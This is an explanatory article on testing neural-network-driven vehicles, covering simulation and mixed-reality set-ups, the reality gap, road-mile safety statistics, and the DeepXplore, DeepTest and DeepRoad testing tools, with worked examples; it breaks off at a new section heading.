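# Simulation and mixed-reality testing of neural-network-driven vehicles

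## What is being tested, and how simulation can mislead

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a person for all or part of a journey. Current systems depend on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. A network may handle years of ordinary traffic and then miss a pedestrian in strange light, and nobody can find that weakness beforehand by reading the code. Developers therefore look for failures by altering recorded camera images, building simulated towns for the software to drive in, rendering photorealistic scenes, or inserting virtual pedestrians into a real car's sensor data. These tests are usually cheaper and safer than driving on public roads, but it is hard to know whether the real vehicle would pass or fail in the same way on a real road.

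### Driving systems, sensors and edge cases

A modular system splits the driving task into a chain of parts. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects and road markings, localisation estimates the vehicle's own position, planning chooses a path, and control converts that path into steering, braking and acceleration. Autoware, an open-source driving system, follows this pattern. In an end-to-end system, a neural network maps sensor data directly to driving commands or to a planned path. Nvidia's Dave-2, which computes steering from camera images, is a well-known early example. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) notes that a learned mapping can replace the whole chain or only part of it.

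The architecture matters to a tester mainly when something goes wrong. If a vehicle with a modular system hits a pedestrian, the tester can check whether the pedestrian was on the list of detected objects. An end-to-end system may have nothing to inspect between the image and the brake command. But a fault in one module doesn't necessarily make the whole vehicle fail, since a planner may still work when a detection arrives slightly late.

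Most of the tests in this field feed the system camera images, lidar data or both. A camera delivers a grid of pixels with colour and brightness. It picks up traffic lights and lane markings well, but it measures no distances directly and it depends on whatever light the scene provides. Lidar sends out its own laser light and computes distances from what comes back. The result is a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions without colour. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small test car whose sensor first produces a depth map, an image that holds a distance *z* in every pixel. Software then places the pixel in column *i* and row *j* at

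*x* = (*i* − *c*ₓ) · *z* / *f*ₓ  and  *y* = (*j* − *c*ᵧ) · *z* / *f*ᵧ,

where *c*ₓ and *c*ᵧ mark the optical centre of the image and *f*ₓ and *f*ᵧ are the focal lengths in pixels. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a surface 10 metres away that appears 100 pixels right of centre lies 2 metres to the right. Anyone who simulates a camera has to get the light right. For lidar, the geometry of the scene and the strength of the returning light matter more.

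An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, in which the system may fail. A January 2026 crash in Santa Monica involved several such conditions. According to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*, a driverless taxi struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning school drop-off, causing minor injuries. Double-parked cars and children are both common near schools, but combinations quickly become rare as more conditions are added. Suppose one mile in a hundred leads into a low sun and one mile in ten thousand has a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. If the two are independent, a car meets both in the same mile about once in a million miles.

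### Why road miles alone cannot settle safety

The obvious way to test a driving system is to let it drive and count the crashes. If it drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate is about 3/*n* per mile. Let *p* be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Setting e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

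*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts the human benchmark at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance a system would have to drive without a fatal crash to show that it is probably no worse than the average, which is about 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but first quarters usually run below the year as a whole. A decade earlier, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's report for the research organisation RAND, used a rate of 1.09 to reach 275 million miles, and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

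Measuring the fatality rate takes far longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive until (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths had occurred to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars, and a safer system would need even longer.

The benchmark also depends on what one counts. The US National Safety Council (NSC) lists 39,254 deaths in 2024 in 36,297 fatal crashes, which involved 55,620 drivers. A test fleet counts fatal crashes involving its own vehicles, so the fairest human figure is probably the number of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile, which was about 1.7 per 100 million miles in 2024. The fleet would then need to drive roughly 180 million miles without a fatal crash, which is still the same order of magnitude.

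Waymo, the driverless-taxi operator owned by Alphabet, has now driven that far, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 by its own count. The 3/*n* rule doesn't fit its record, because the rule assumes no fatal crashes. *Data*, a report from a Tucson news site, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. Regardless of fault, a single fatal crash raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance needed to about 430 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small to test fatal crashes separately. It also advises against comparing its record with the national average, because crash rates vary considerably from place to place.

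The road evidence is much stronger for more common events. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, the 3/*n* rule requires only about 4 million miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its local human benchmark. But such a figure is available only after the cars are on the road, and it pools many versions of the software, while each new version starts with no miles of its own. Engineers also cannot infer from an average over all driving how the car will behave in low sun next to a parked van.

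### Open loop, closed loop and the test oracle

That situation is a useful running example. The details are invented, but the numbers are ordinary. A car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a low sun. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead and stays in the car's path. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs just under 14 metres to stop. The system therefore has about 6 metres, or 0.45 seconds, to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes.

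In an open-loop test, the tester runs the driving system on fixed recorded inputs, such as a video of this scene. Whatever the system outputs for one frame, the next frame stays the same. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a vehicle, real or simulated, and so changes what its sensors deliver next. With *s* for the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, *o* for the sensor data and *a* for the driving command, a closed-loop test repeats this cycle:

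*o*ₜ = *g*(*s*ₜ),  *a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ),  *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The function *g* represents sensing, π represents the driving system, and *f* represents the motion of the car and everything around it. An open-loop test evaluates only π.

Open-loop tests are quick and suit searches through many thousands of images, including those that rely on neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates above a threshold. However, they don't show how errors affect the drive. If the camera delivers 20 frames a second, one missed frame delays the car's response by 0.05 seconds, which is within its margin. Nine missed frames in a row use up the whole margin, while nine scattered over a long approach may do no harm, but a simple count of misses scores both cases the same. Open-loop tests can also make a serious steering error look trivial. An error that shifts the car 2 centimetres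 sideways per frame looks small in each recorded image because the next image again comes from the middle of the lane. In closed loop, the car is 40 centimetres off after one second, and the camera now delivers views that may have been scarce in training.

Every test also needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Stocco (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, contrasts the oracle for a network on its own with the oracle for a driving vehicle. For the network, it can be as simple as subtracting one value from another, so values of 0.23 and 0.25 give an error of 0.02. Someone still has to choose how large an error counts as a failure.

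It is not always clear what counts as a failure for a vehicle in motion. Collisions and departures from the road are clear enough, but Stocco's examples also include a car that takes too long and one that jitters. A system that brakes for every shadow would pass any test that counted only collisions. Treating every collision as a failure would also be a mistake. If the pedestrian in the example stepped out 5 metres ahead instead of 20, no braking could prevent the crash, and testers would learn nothing about the software from the result. Testers must also decide whether a car that passes a pedestrian with 30 centimetres to spare has failed, and their decision changes how many failures they count in the same set of runs.

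### From the simulator to the road

Closed-loop tests differ in how much of the loop is real. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the real driving software, or something close to it, and simulates everything else. A simulator generates the sensor data, takes the driving commands and computes where the virtual car goes. Testers can run many of these tests in parallel and let the virtual car crash as often as needed.

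Vehicle-in-the-loop testing drives a real vehicle, with real tyres, motor and delays, but feeds its software simulated sensor data. In the set-up that Lambertenghi and colleagues built for their 2025 comparison, the simulator renders the sensor data, the driving system computes a command from it, and the physical car carries out the command. A tracking system measures the car's position and passes it back to the simulator, which renders the next view from there. The car may be steering around a virtual obstacle on an empty floor.

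In mixed-reality testing, the simulator renders only selected objects, such as a pedestrian, and software merges them into the live camera image or lidar data. The road, the sunlight and the dirt on the lens are still real, but the inserted pedestrian's appearance and movement are artificial.

In real-world testing, on a closed track or a public road, nothing in the cycle is simulated. However, a track test of the low-sun case would normally use a dummy pedestrian for safety.

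| Set-up | Vehicle and its motion | Sensor data | Pedestrians and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated | Usually simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual objects merged in | Virtual ones added to real ones |
| Real-world | Real | Real | Real, or dummies on a track |

People use these names more loosely in practice than the table suggests. In their 2026 mapping study of the field, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that such labels do not specify which components are simulated, and they record scenario, road users, perception, localisation, actuation and control hardware separately. Another method, hardware-in-the-loop testing, runs a physical component such as the car's control computer on simulated inputs while no car moves.

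### The reality gap and its two errors

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what happens in the corresponding real one. Part of it is the perception gap, which arises because simulated sensor data differ from real sensor data, making the simulated *g* differ from the true one. Another part is the actuation gap, a difference in *f* that arises because the simulated vehicle does not move quite as the real one does. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing narrows the actuation gap but leaves the perception gap mostly open. Mixed reality aims to narrow both, but neither method removes the differences between a scripted pedestrian and a real one.

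These differences matter to a developer if they change the verdict, and in the low-sun example they can do so in either direction. Suppose the simulated glare hides the pedestrian for 0.2 seconds, but the real camera, behind a dusty windscreen, loses the pedestrian for 0.8 seconds. Both cars brake as soon as detection returns. The simulated car stops more than 3 metres short of the pedestrian and passes the test. The real car travels 11 metres before it starts to brake, then hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. The result is false confidence, meaning a pass in an artificial test where the real vehicle would fail.

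The reverse can also happen. If the simulator draws the sun as a huge white patch that a good camera would never record, the simulated car could hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h while the real one stops in time. This failure is a false alarm, and engineers may spend weeks on a defect that exists only in the simulator.

A difference in braking between the simulated and real cars can create false confidence on its own. Suppose both cameras lose the pedestrian for 0.3 seconds, which is within the margin, but the real brakes take 0.2 seconds longer to respond than the simulated ones. The simulated car stops in time, but the real car hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h. Small discrepancies have this effect only when the outcome is already close, but searches for edge cases tend to produce close outcomes.

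A false pass in simulation is harder to catch than a false crash. A team will notice a simulated crash and, if they doubt it, can try to reproduce it on a track with a dummy. A false pass is hidden among thousands of other passes, and repeating them all with a real car would bring back the cost that simulation was meant to avoid. To estimate false confidence, the team therefore has to rerun a sample of the passed tests in reality.

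Some simulators can also produce different outcomes when the same test is run twice. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish this from the reality gap, but it makes the gap harder to measure because a disagreement between one simulated run and one real run may be due to chance.

### Real-looking images, likely scenarios and verdicts that transfer

People who call a test "realistic" may mean that the sensor image looks like a real one, that the scenario is likely to occur on a road, or that the real car would get the same pass or fail result. Researchers also use the term "reality gap" inconsistently. In their 2025 comparison, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that some authors use it for the likelihood of scenarios, a sense they leave aside.

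A test can have any one of these properties without the other two. A photorealistic simulator might show a pedestrian standing on the roof of a moving lorry in front of a low sun. The image would convince a human viewer, but the scenario hardly ever happens, and the verdict could be wrong if the simulated car brakes better than the real one. A pedestrian crossing the road in a crude, cartoon-like simulator is a likely scenario, but the image looks false, and a network trained on real images may miss the pedestrian for that reason alone. A test of a car that uses lidar data to decide when to brake might place a plain grey box in the middle of an empty motorway. The scene looks artificial and is unlikely to occur, but if the simulated distances and braking are accurate, the real car will probably do what the simulated one did.

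A better picture does not necessarily make a better test. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that reducing a discrepancy or including real-world content does not alone establish that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict. A person may immediately notice the wrong shade of asphalt, even if it makes no difference to the network, but overlook a faint pattern of image noise that changes the network's output.

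A developer looking for defects to repair needs the simulator's verdict to hold for the real car. An odd scenario may still be useful if it exposes a fault that would also matter in ordinary traffic. To estimate how often the car will crash, the developer also needs to know how likely each scenario is, because a thousand simulated failures in situations that almost never arise may add less to the crash rate than one failure in a situation that cars meet every day.

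## Altering recorded images under the guidance of neuron coverage

Automated testing of driving networks began in 2017 and 2018 with the research tools DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepRoad. Until then, developers mostly collected and labelled road images by hand, or ran simulations without examining what happened inside the network. The new tools change the light or weather in recorded camera frames and flag frames on which the steering output looks wrong. DeepXplore and DeepTest also monitor the network's neurons to help choose the alterations. All three run open-loop tests, and on driving networks they check only the steering.

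These studies shared material from Udacity, an online-education company that had held a public contest to predict a human driver's steering angle from video. The recordings pair each frame from a camera behind the windscreen with the driver's steering angle at that moment. Contestants also published their networks, so university researchers could test steering networks without access to a carmaker's software.

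### Counting active neurons

A neuron in a network adds up the numbers it receives, each multiplied by a weight, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. On any one image, some neurons output large values and many output little or nothing. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed neuron coverage as a measure of how much of the network a set of test images exercises. With *N* for the set of neurons, *T* for the set of test inputs, out(*n*, *x*) for the output of neuron *n* on input *x*, and *t* for a threshold,

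NCov(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|.

Take an invented network of six neurons and two test images, with all outputs on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Image B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

At a threshold of 0.2, image A activates neurons 1, 3 and 5, and image B activates neurons 1, 2 and 6. Together they activate five of the six neurons, so the coverage is 83%. At a threshold of 0.75, only neuron 1 counts as activated, and the coverage drops to 17%. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold, and researchers have used both values. Pei and colleagues chose 0.75 for one of their comparisons, and Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built DeepTest, chose 0.2.

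The formula printed in *DeepXplore* counts a neuron as covered only if it exceeds the threshold on every input. This is presumably a mistake, because adding tests could then never raise coverage, and Pei and colleagues write "at least one input" when they describe their experiments. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) also uses the "at least one" form.

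Huang and colleagues describe neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that a set of tests executes. Tests cannot expose a mistake in a branch they never enter, so low statement coverage is a sign that part of the program is untested. Statement coverage is not a useful sign for a neural network, because the same few lines of code multiply and add for every image. When Pei and colleagues ran ten random images through each of three driving networks, they executed 100% of the code, but only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons had activations above 0.75.

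Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to statement coverage. A statement either runs or doesn't, whereas a neuron's output can take many values. With a threshold of 0.75, an output of 0.8 counts and an output of 0.7 doesn't, although the two influence later layers almost equally. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the network's output is right. An image that activates no new neuron adds nothing to the score, even if the network steers towards a wall. Researchers soon disputed whether raising coverage helps to find failures at all.

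### DeepXplore: making similar networks disagree

DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It starts with a seed image on which they agree and searches for an altered version on which one of them gives a different answer. The disagreement serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to label the new image by hand. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

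The search maximises a joint objective:

obj(*x*) = Σₖ≠ⱼ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ · *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ · *f*ₙ(*x*).

Here *c* is the prediction that all the networks made on the seed image, and *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* assigns to it. The tool picks network *j* at random. The function *f*ₙ gives the output of neuron *n*, which no earlier test has activated. The objective rises when the other networks still predict *c*, when network *j* stops predicting it, and when neuron *n* becomes active.

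Suppose three networks give "left" probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, and the tool picks the third. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the values that Pei and colleagues used for driving, the objective starts at 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.85 = 0.85 while the chosen neuron outputs 0. Some steps later, the probabilities might be 0.85, 0.75 and 0.30 and the neuron's output 0.4, which raises the objective to 0.85 + 0.75 − 0.30 + 0.04 = 1.34. Of the 0.49 gain, 0.45 comes from the disagreement and 0.04 from the neuron. The formula suits networks that choose among fixed answers. For networks that output a steering angle, the same idea amounts to pushing one network's angle away from the others'.

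The tool climbs towards a higher objective by gradient ascent. It computes how much the objective would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, moves the pixels in the direction that raises the objective, and repeats:

*x* ← *x* + *s* · ∂obj/∂*x*,

where *s* is the step size. Training a network relies on much the same calculus, but training changes the weights and leaves the images alone, while DeepXplore changes the image and leaves the weights alone. Once the networks disagree, the tool saves the image, updates its record of activated neurons and moves on to another seed. A tester can do this only with full access to the networks' weights.

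If the tool could change every pixel freely, it might produce a speckled pattern that no camera would record. Pei and colleagues therefore limited the changes to three kinds:

- For lighting, the tool adds the same amount to every pixel or subtracts it from every pixel, depending on whether the average gradient is positive or negative.
- For an obstruction in front of the lens, it changes only the pixels within one small rectangle, which it may place anywhere.
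- For dirt on the lens, it darkens several tiny square patches.

The driving tests used three variants of Nvidia's Dave-2 network with 844 to 1,560 neurons each. On ordinary test images all three performed well, with mean squared errors below 0.001. From 2,000 seed images, Pei and colleagues generated images that exposed a disagreement, with 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 for the three networks respectively. Finding the first took about half a second on a laptop. In one example, a network steered left on the original frame but right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

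These counts come from the lighting changes alone, where the tool can only make the whole frame brighter or darker. That makes the results easier to believe than results from a specially constructed noise pattern. But a low sun produces glare in one part of the frame and leaves other parts in shadow, so we can learn little from the experiment about the pedestrian behind the van.

When Pei and colleagues tested the coverage term separately, on networks that recognise handwritten digits, it raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points in three runs. The altered images differed more from their seeds, but the tool found about 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues count this as a benefit, because a tester can inflate the number of failures by making tiny changes to an image that already causes one.

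Disagreement is a weak oracle in other ways. If all the networks learned the same mistake from the same recordings, they agree and the tool reports nothing. The networks may also disagree when their steering angles are all safe, for example on a wide, empty road. In a later account of *DeepXplore*, its developers add that gradients are hard to compute for changes such as snow and rain, and that this kind of search cannot guarantee that a network has no errors.

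### DeepTest: nine transformations and a greedy search

Tian and colleagues did without a second network and tried a wider range of changes. They tested three entries from the Udacity contest. Rambo, which placed second, merges three networks that take the differences between consecutive frames as input. Chauffeur, which placed third, combines an image network with a recurrent network that receives features from the previous 100 frames. Epoch, which placed sixth, is a single image network. Its weights were not public, so Tian and colleagues trained it themselves.

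DeepTest alters frames with nine transformations. For brightness it adds a constant β to every pixel, and for contrast it multiplies every pixel by a constant α. Four transformations move pixels around instead: translation shifts the picture, scaling enlarges it, horizontal shearing slants it and rotation turns it. A small matrix specifies each movement. Rotation by an angle *q*, for instance, sends the pixel at (*x*, *y*) to

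(*x* cos *q* − *y* sin *q*, *x* sin *q* + *y* cos *q*).

Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours. The fog and rain effects are combinations of ready-made Photoshop filters.

Rotations range from 3 to 30 degrees, shifts from 10 to 100 pixels in each direction, and enlargements from 1.5 to 6 times. A slightly loose camera might rotate a frame by 3 degrees, but probably not by 30. The brightness settings add between 10 and 100 to each pixel value, so they imitate overexposure but not dusk.

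Trying every combination of transformations and settings would take too long, so DeepTest uses a greedy search, which keeps any combination that helps and builds on it. The steps are:

1. Take an image from a stack that initially holds the seed images.
2. Choose two transformations and random settings for each, with preference for a transformation that has already raised coverage on this image.
3. Apply both to the image and run the network on the result.
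4. If new neurons become active, save the altered image as a test, put it on the stack for further alteration and remember the two transformations.
5. If not, count a failed try, and after a set number of failures go on to the next image in the stack.

The tool returns successful images to the stack, so it can alter them repeatedly. This is how it reaches unusual combinations of alterations, but each round may also make the image less like anything a camera would record.

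Tian and colleagues started with 100 seed images and compared the guided search with 7,000 unguided images, made by applying seven transformations at ten settings each. In one of Rambo's three sub-networks, the seeds activated 30% of the neurons, the unguided images 58% and the guided images 70%. This is the largest gain they report, 134% over the seeds but only 21% over the unguided images. In Chauffeur's image network, the corresponding figures were 46%, 75% and 88%. Another of Rambo's sub-networks had little room for improvement because the seeds alone activated 97% of its neurons. However, the guided search needed only 254 images for Chauffeur's image network, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo.

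To justify using coverage as a guide, Tian and colleagues tested whether it varies with the network's output by correlating the coverage of individual images with the steering angle. The rank correlations were −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. All three were statistically significant, and they concluded that coverage tracks the diversity of inputs and outputs. Only Epoch's figure offers much support for that conclusion. A correlation of −0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in ranks, and a large sample can make even such a weak correlation significant. A correlation between coverage and steering angle also doesn't establish that coverage correlates with steering errors.

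### An oracle from metamorphic relations

A tool that produces thousands of new images also needs a way to judge the network's answers. DeepTest does this with a metamorphic relation, a rule that connects a program's outputs on related inputs. If *p* is the program, *f* a change to the input and *g* the corresponding change to the output, the relation is

*p*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*p*(*x*)).

A program that computes sines should satisfy sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), a relation that a tester can check without knowing the sine of any number. Similarly, adding fog to a road image should leave a network's steering angle unchanged, and mirroring an image of a plain road should reverse the angle.

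Demanding exactly the same angle would be too strict, because a car can safely follow slightly different paths. Tian and colleagues therefore tied the tolerance to the network's usual error. Let θ̂ᵢ be the human driver's angle for frame *i*, θₒᵢ the network's output on the original frame and θₜᵢ its output on the altered frame. The mean squared error on the *n* original frames is

MSEₒ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (θ̂ᵢ − θₒᵢ)²,

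and the altered frame passes if

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSEₒ.

Tian and colleagues list Chauffeur's mean squared error as 0.06, on a scale where 1 is 25 degrees. With λ = 5, the limit on squared error is 5 × 0.06 = 0.30. Suppose the human driver steered 2 degrees (0.08) to one side, and the network's output on the foggy frame is 12.5 degrees (−0.50) to the other. The squared error is (0.08 + 0.50)² ≈ 0.34, so the frame counts as a failure. With λ = 6, the limit would be 0.36, and the same output would pass.

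At λ = 5, an error of up to √0.30 × 25 ≈ 13.7 degrees is acceptable, which is very lenient for a car at speed. The real tolerance may have been tighter, because Chauffeur's 0.06 is probably a root mean squared error. Udacity ranked the contest entries by that measure, and the winner scored about 0.05. If Chauffeur's mean squared error was actually 0.06² = 0.0036, the tolerance at λ = 5 would be about 3.4 degrees.

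Unlike a pure metamorphic relation, the relaxed rule compares the output on the altered frame with the human angle and ignores the network's output on the original frame. If the network was already far off on the clear image, the foggy copy can count as a failure even if the fog changed nothing. The rule also requires a human angle for every seed, which the recordings supply automatically.

Some transformations change the correct answer too. If the picture turns by 30 degrees or shifts by 100 pixels, nobody knows without looking at it what the car should do. For the simple transformations, DeepTest therefore counts failures only at settings where the average error stays close to that on the original frames:

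|MSE at this setting − MSEₒ| ≤ ε.

This filter removes many false alarms, but it can also hide serious weaknesses. If a network does badly on most frames at a realistic setting, the average error rises and the filter discards that setting. Tian and colleagues exempted fog, rain and the guided combinations from the filter. Epoch's error rose from 0.10 to 0.18 in fog, so without the exemption the filter would have excluded all of its fog failures at ε = 0.03, the value they used for their main results.

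### What DeepTest found

With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 erroneous behaviours in the three networks. The total depends heavily on the tolerance:

| λ | Simple transformations | Fog | Rain | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 | 16,957 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
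| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 7 | 89 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 | 4,829 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

The body text of the DeepTest paper swaps the fog and rain counts at λ = 5, but the separate counts for each network confirm the order in the table.

Failures under simple transformations almost disappear as the tolerance grows, so most of them were moderate errors. Fog failures persist more, with nearly a third remaining at λ = 10. But 4,112 of the 4,448 fog failures at λ = 5 came from Rambo, compared with 201 from Chauffeur and 135 from Epoch. This may be partly because Rambo receives only the differences between consecutive frames, which shrink when a filter lowers contrast. Rambo's fog failures make up 65% of the headline total, so thousands of failing frames may reflect a single weakness that an engineer would repair once.

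Other weaknesses were just as specific to one network. Rain caused 650 failures in Chauffeur but only 64 in Epoch and 27 in Rambo. All 23 shearing failures came from Rambo, and all 13 rotation failures from Epoch. This breakdown is probably more useful to a developer than the total, because it indicates which conditions to investigate for each network.

Tian and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and judged 130 of them to be false positives, meaning that the steering output was safe. The share was about 2% overall, but ranged from under 1% for fog to almost 6% for the guided combinations and 8% for the simple transformations. They describe this inspection as subjective. It also checked only whether the angle suited the altered picture, so an output could be judged unsafe in a picture that no real fog would produce. They did not estimate how many dangerous outputs the rule had missed.

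The altered images also proved useful for training. Tian and colleagues added fog and rain to one recording, retrained Epoch on 66% of the altered images and tested it on the remaining 34%. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the original frames. However, they split the frames at random, and neighbouring frames look almost alike, so many test images had near-copies in the training set. The network had also seen the same artificial fog in training. The experiment shows that Epoch could learn to cope with the filter, but its performance in real fog would have to be tested separately.

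### DeepRoad: learned weather instead of filters

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that DeepTest's synthetic weather looked unrealistic. Its fog darkens the frame and mixes in a smoke-like pattern, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Its rain consists of lines drawn over a sharp picture, although a wet lens or windscreen would usually blur the view. When a network fails on such an image, the tester cannot tell whether the network or the test is at fault. Simple filters also cannot produce a snow-covered road, because snow changes the surface of the road, the trees and everything beside them.

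DeepRoad replaces the filters with UNIT, an image-translation network that learns what snow or rain looks like from real pictures. Zhang and colleagues used sunny frames from the Udacity recordings, 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of heavy snow, and 1,000 from another of hard rain. The pictures did not have to show the same roads, which is useful because filming the same drive with identical traffic in both sunshine and a snowstorm is difficult.

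For each kind of weather, UNIT trains an encoder *E*, which compresses a picture into a short numerical code, and a generator *G*, which draws a picture from such a code. The codes for sunny and snowy pictures share one space, so that the code should describe the scene and the generator should supply the weather. With 1 for sunshine and 2 for snow, the translation of a sunny frame *x* is

τ(*x*) = *G*₂(*E*₁(*x*)).

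Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real snowy pictures from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. This training makes the result look snowy, but it would not by itself keep the road where it was in the original frame. UNIT therefore also penalises differences between the original frame and the frame produced by translating it into snow and back, *G*₁(*E*₂(τ(*x*))).

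DeepRoad translates every sunny frame without using neuron coverage. It counts an inconsistency whenever the network's steering angles for the original *x* and the translation τ(*x*) differ by more than a chosen bound. Unlike DeepTest's rule, this comparison needs no human steering angles, but a network that steered straight ahead on every image would pass it.

Zhang and colleagues tested Chauffeur and two other Udacity entries, Autumn and Rwightman, with these results:

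| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the contest, where the footage was sunny, but Rwightman was the steadiest of the three in artificial snow and rain. Accuracy on ordinary recordings was evidently a poor guide to how a network would respond to unfamiliar images.

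Autumn's count of inconsistent pairs in rain is 5,279 at every bound, so each of those pairs differed by more than 40 degrees. That looks odd for footage from a motorway-like road, where a driver hardly turns the wheel. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn suffers because it uses no memory of earlier frames. Another possible explanation is the test itself. Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the picture from one frame to the next, but DeepRoad translates each frame separately. If the artificial rain changes texture between frames, the optical flow will include movement that never took place, and some or all of Autumn's failures could be false alarms.

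Chauffeur is the only network that both groups tested. In rain, DeepTest reported 650 failures with its filter at λ = 5, and DeepRoad reported 710 at 10 degrees. The similarity means little because the groups used different images and defined failure differently.

A convincing generated image can still break the metamorphic relation. Zhang and colleagues warn that the translation network may drop trees or cars from the scene, and nobody controls which ones. If the car ahead disappears, the correct response may change too. Zhang and colleagues also had no reliable measure of realism and relied mainly on readers to compare the generated images with real ones.

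The training recordings were all made in sunshine, so failures in snow are less surprising. Zhang and colleagues expect that networks trained on more data would produce far fewer inconsistencies. They also built a filter that rejects unfamiliar images before the driving network uses them. It extracts visual features with VGGNet, a network trained to recognise objects, and measures how far a new image lies from the training images. In tests on real images, it rejected all the rainy scenes and 85% of the snowy ones, but also 21% of the sunny ones. A car that handed control back to its driver on one sunny frame in five would be unusable, so the threshold would have to be adjusted or the decision based on many frames.

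### From a wrong angle to a wrong path

None of these tests would expose the failure in the low-sun example, because the car should brake for the pedestrian and the networks in these studies output only a steering angle. If the glare hid the pedestrian and the angle stayed the same, DeepTest and DeepRoad would both record a pass.

Even for steering, judging how serious an error is requires knowing its duration as well as its size on one frame. Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles travels at 30 km/h with its front wheels pointing 10 degrees in the wrong direction. If this lasts for one frame of 0.05 seconds, the car moves sideways by less than a centimetre and ends up heading about 1.6 degrees off course, which correct outputs on the next few frames can easily fix. If it lasts for a full second, the car ends up about 2.2 metres to the side and probably out of its lane. DeepRoad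 would record one inconsistency in the first case and 20 in the second but, as with missed detections, the count does not show whether the 20 were consecutive.

An open-loop test also cannot show whether the network would recover from its own error. The University of Tartu's *Rally Estonia Challenge 2023 Results* (2023) scored driving networks on a real car by how many times the safety driver intervened over 9 kilometres of rally track. This score counts a steering error only if the car gets into a situation that the safety driver considers unsafe, whatever the steering angle was on any single frame.

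## Whether higher neuron coverage finds more failures

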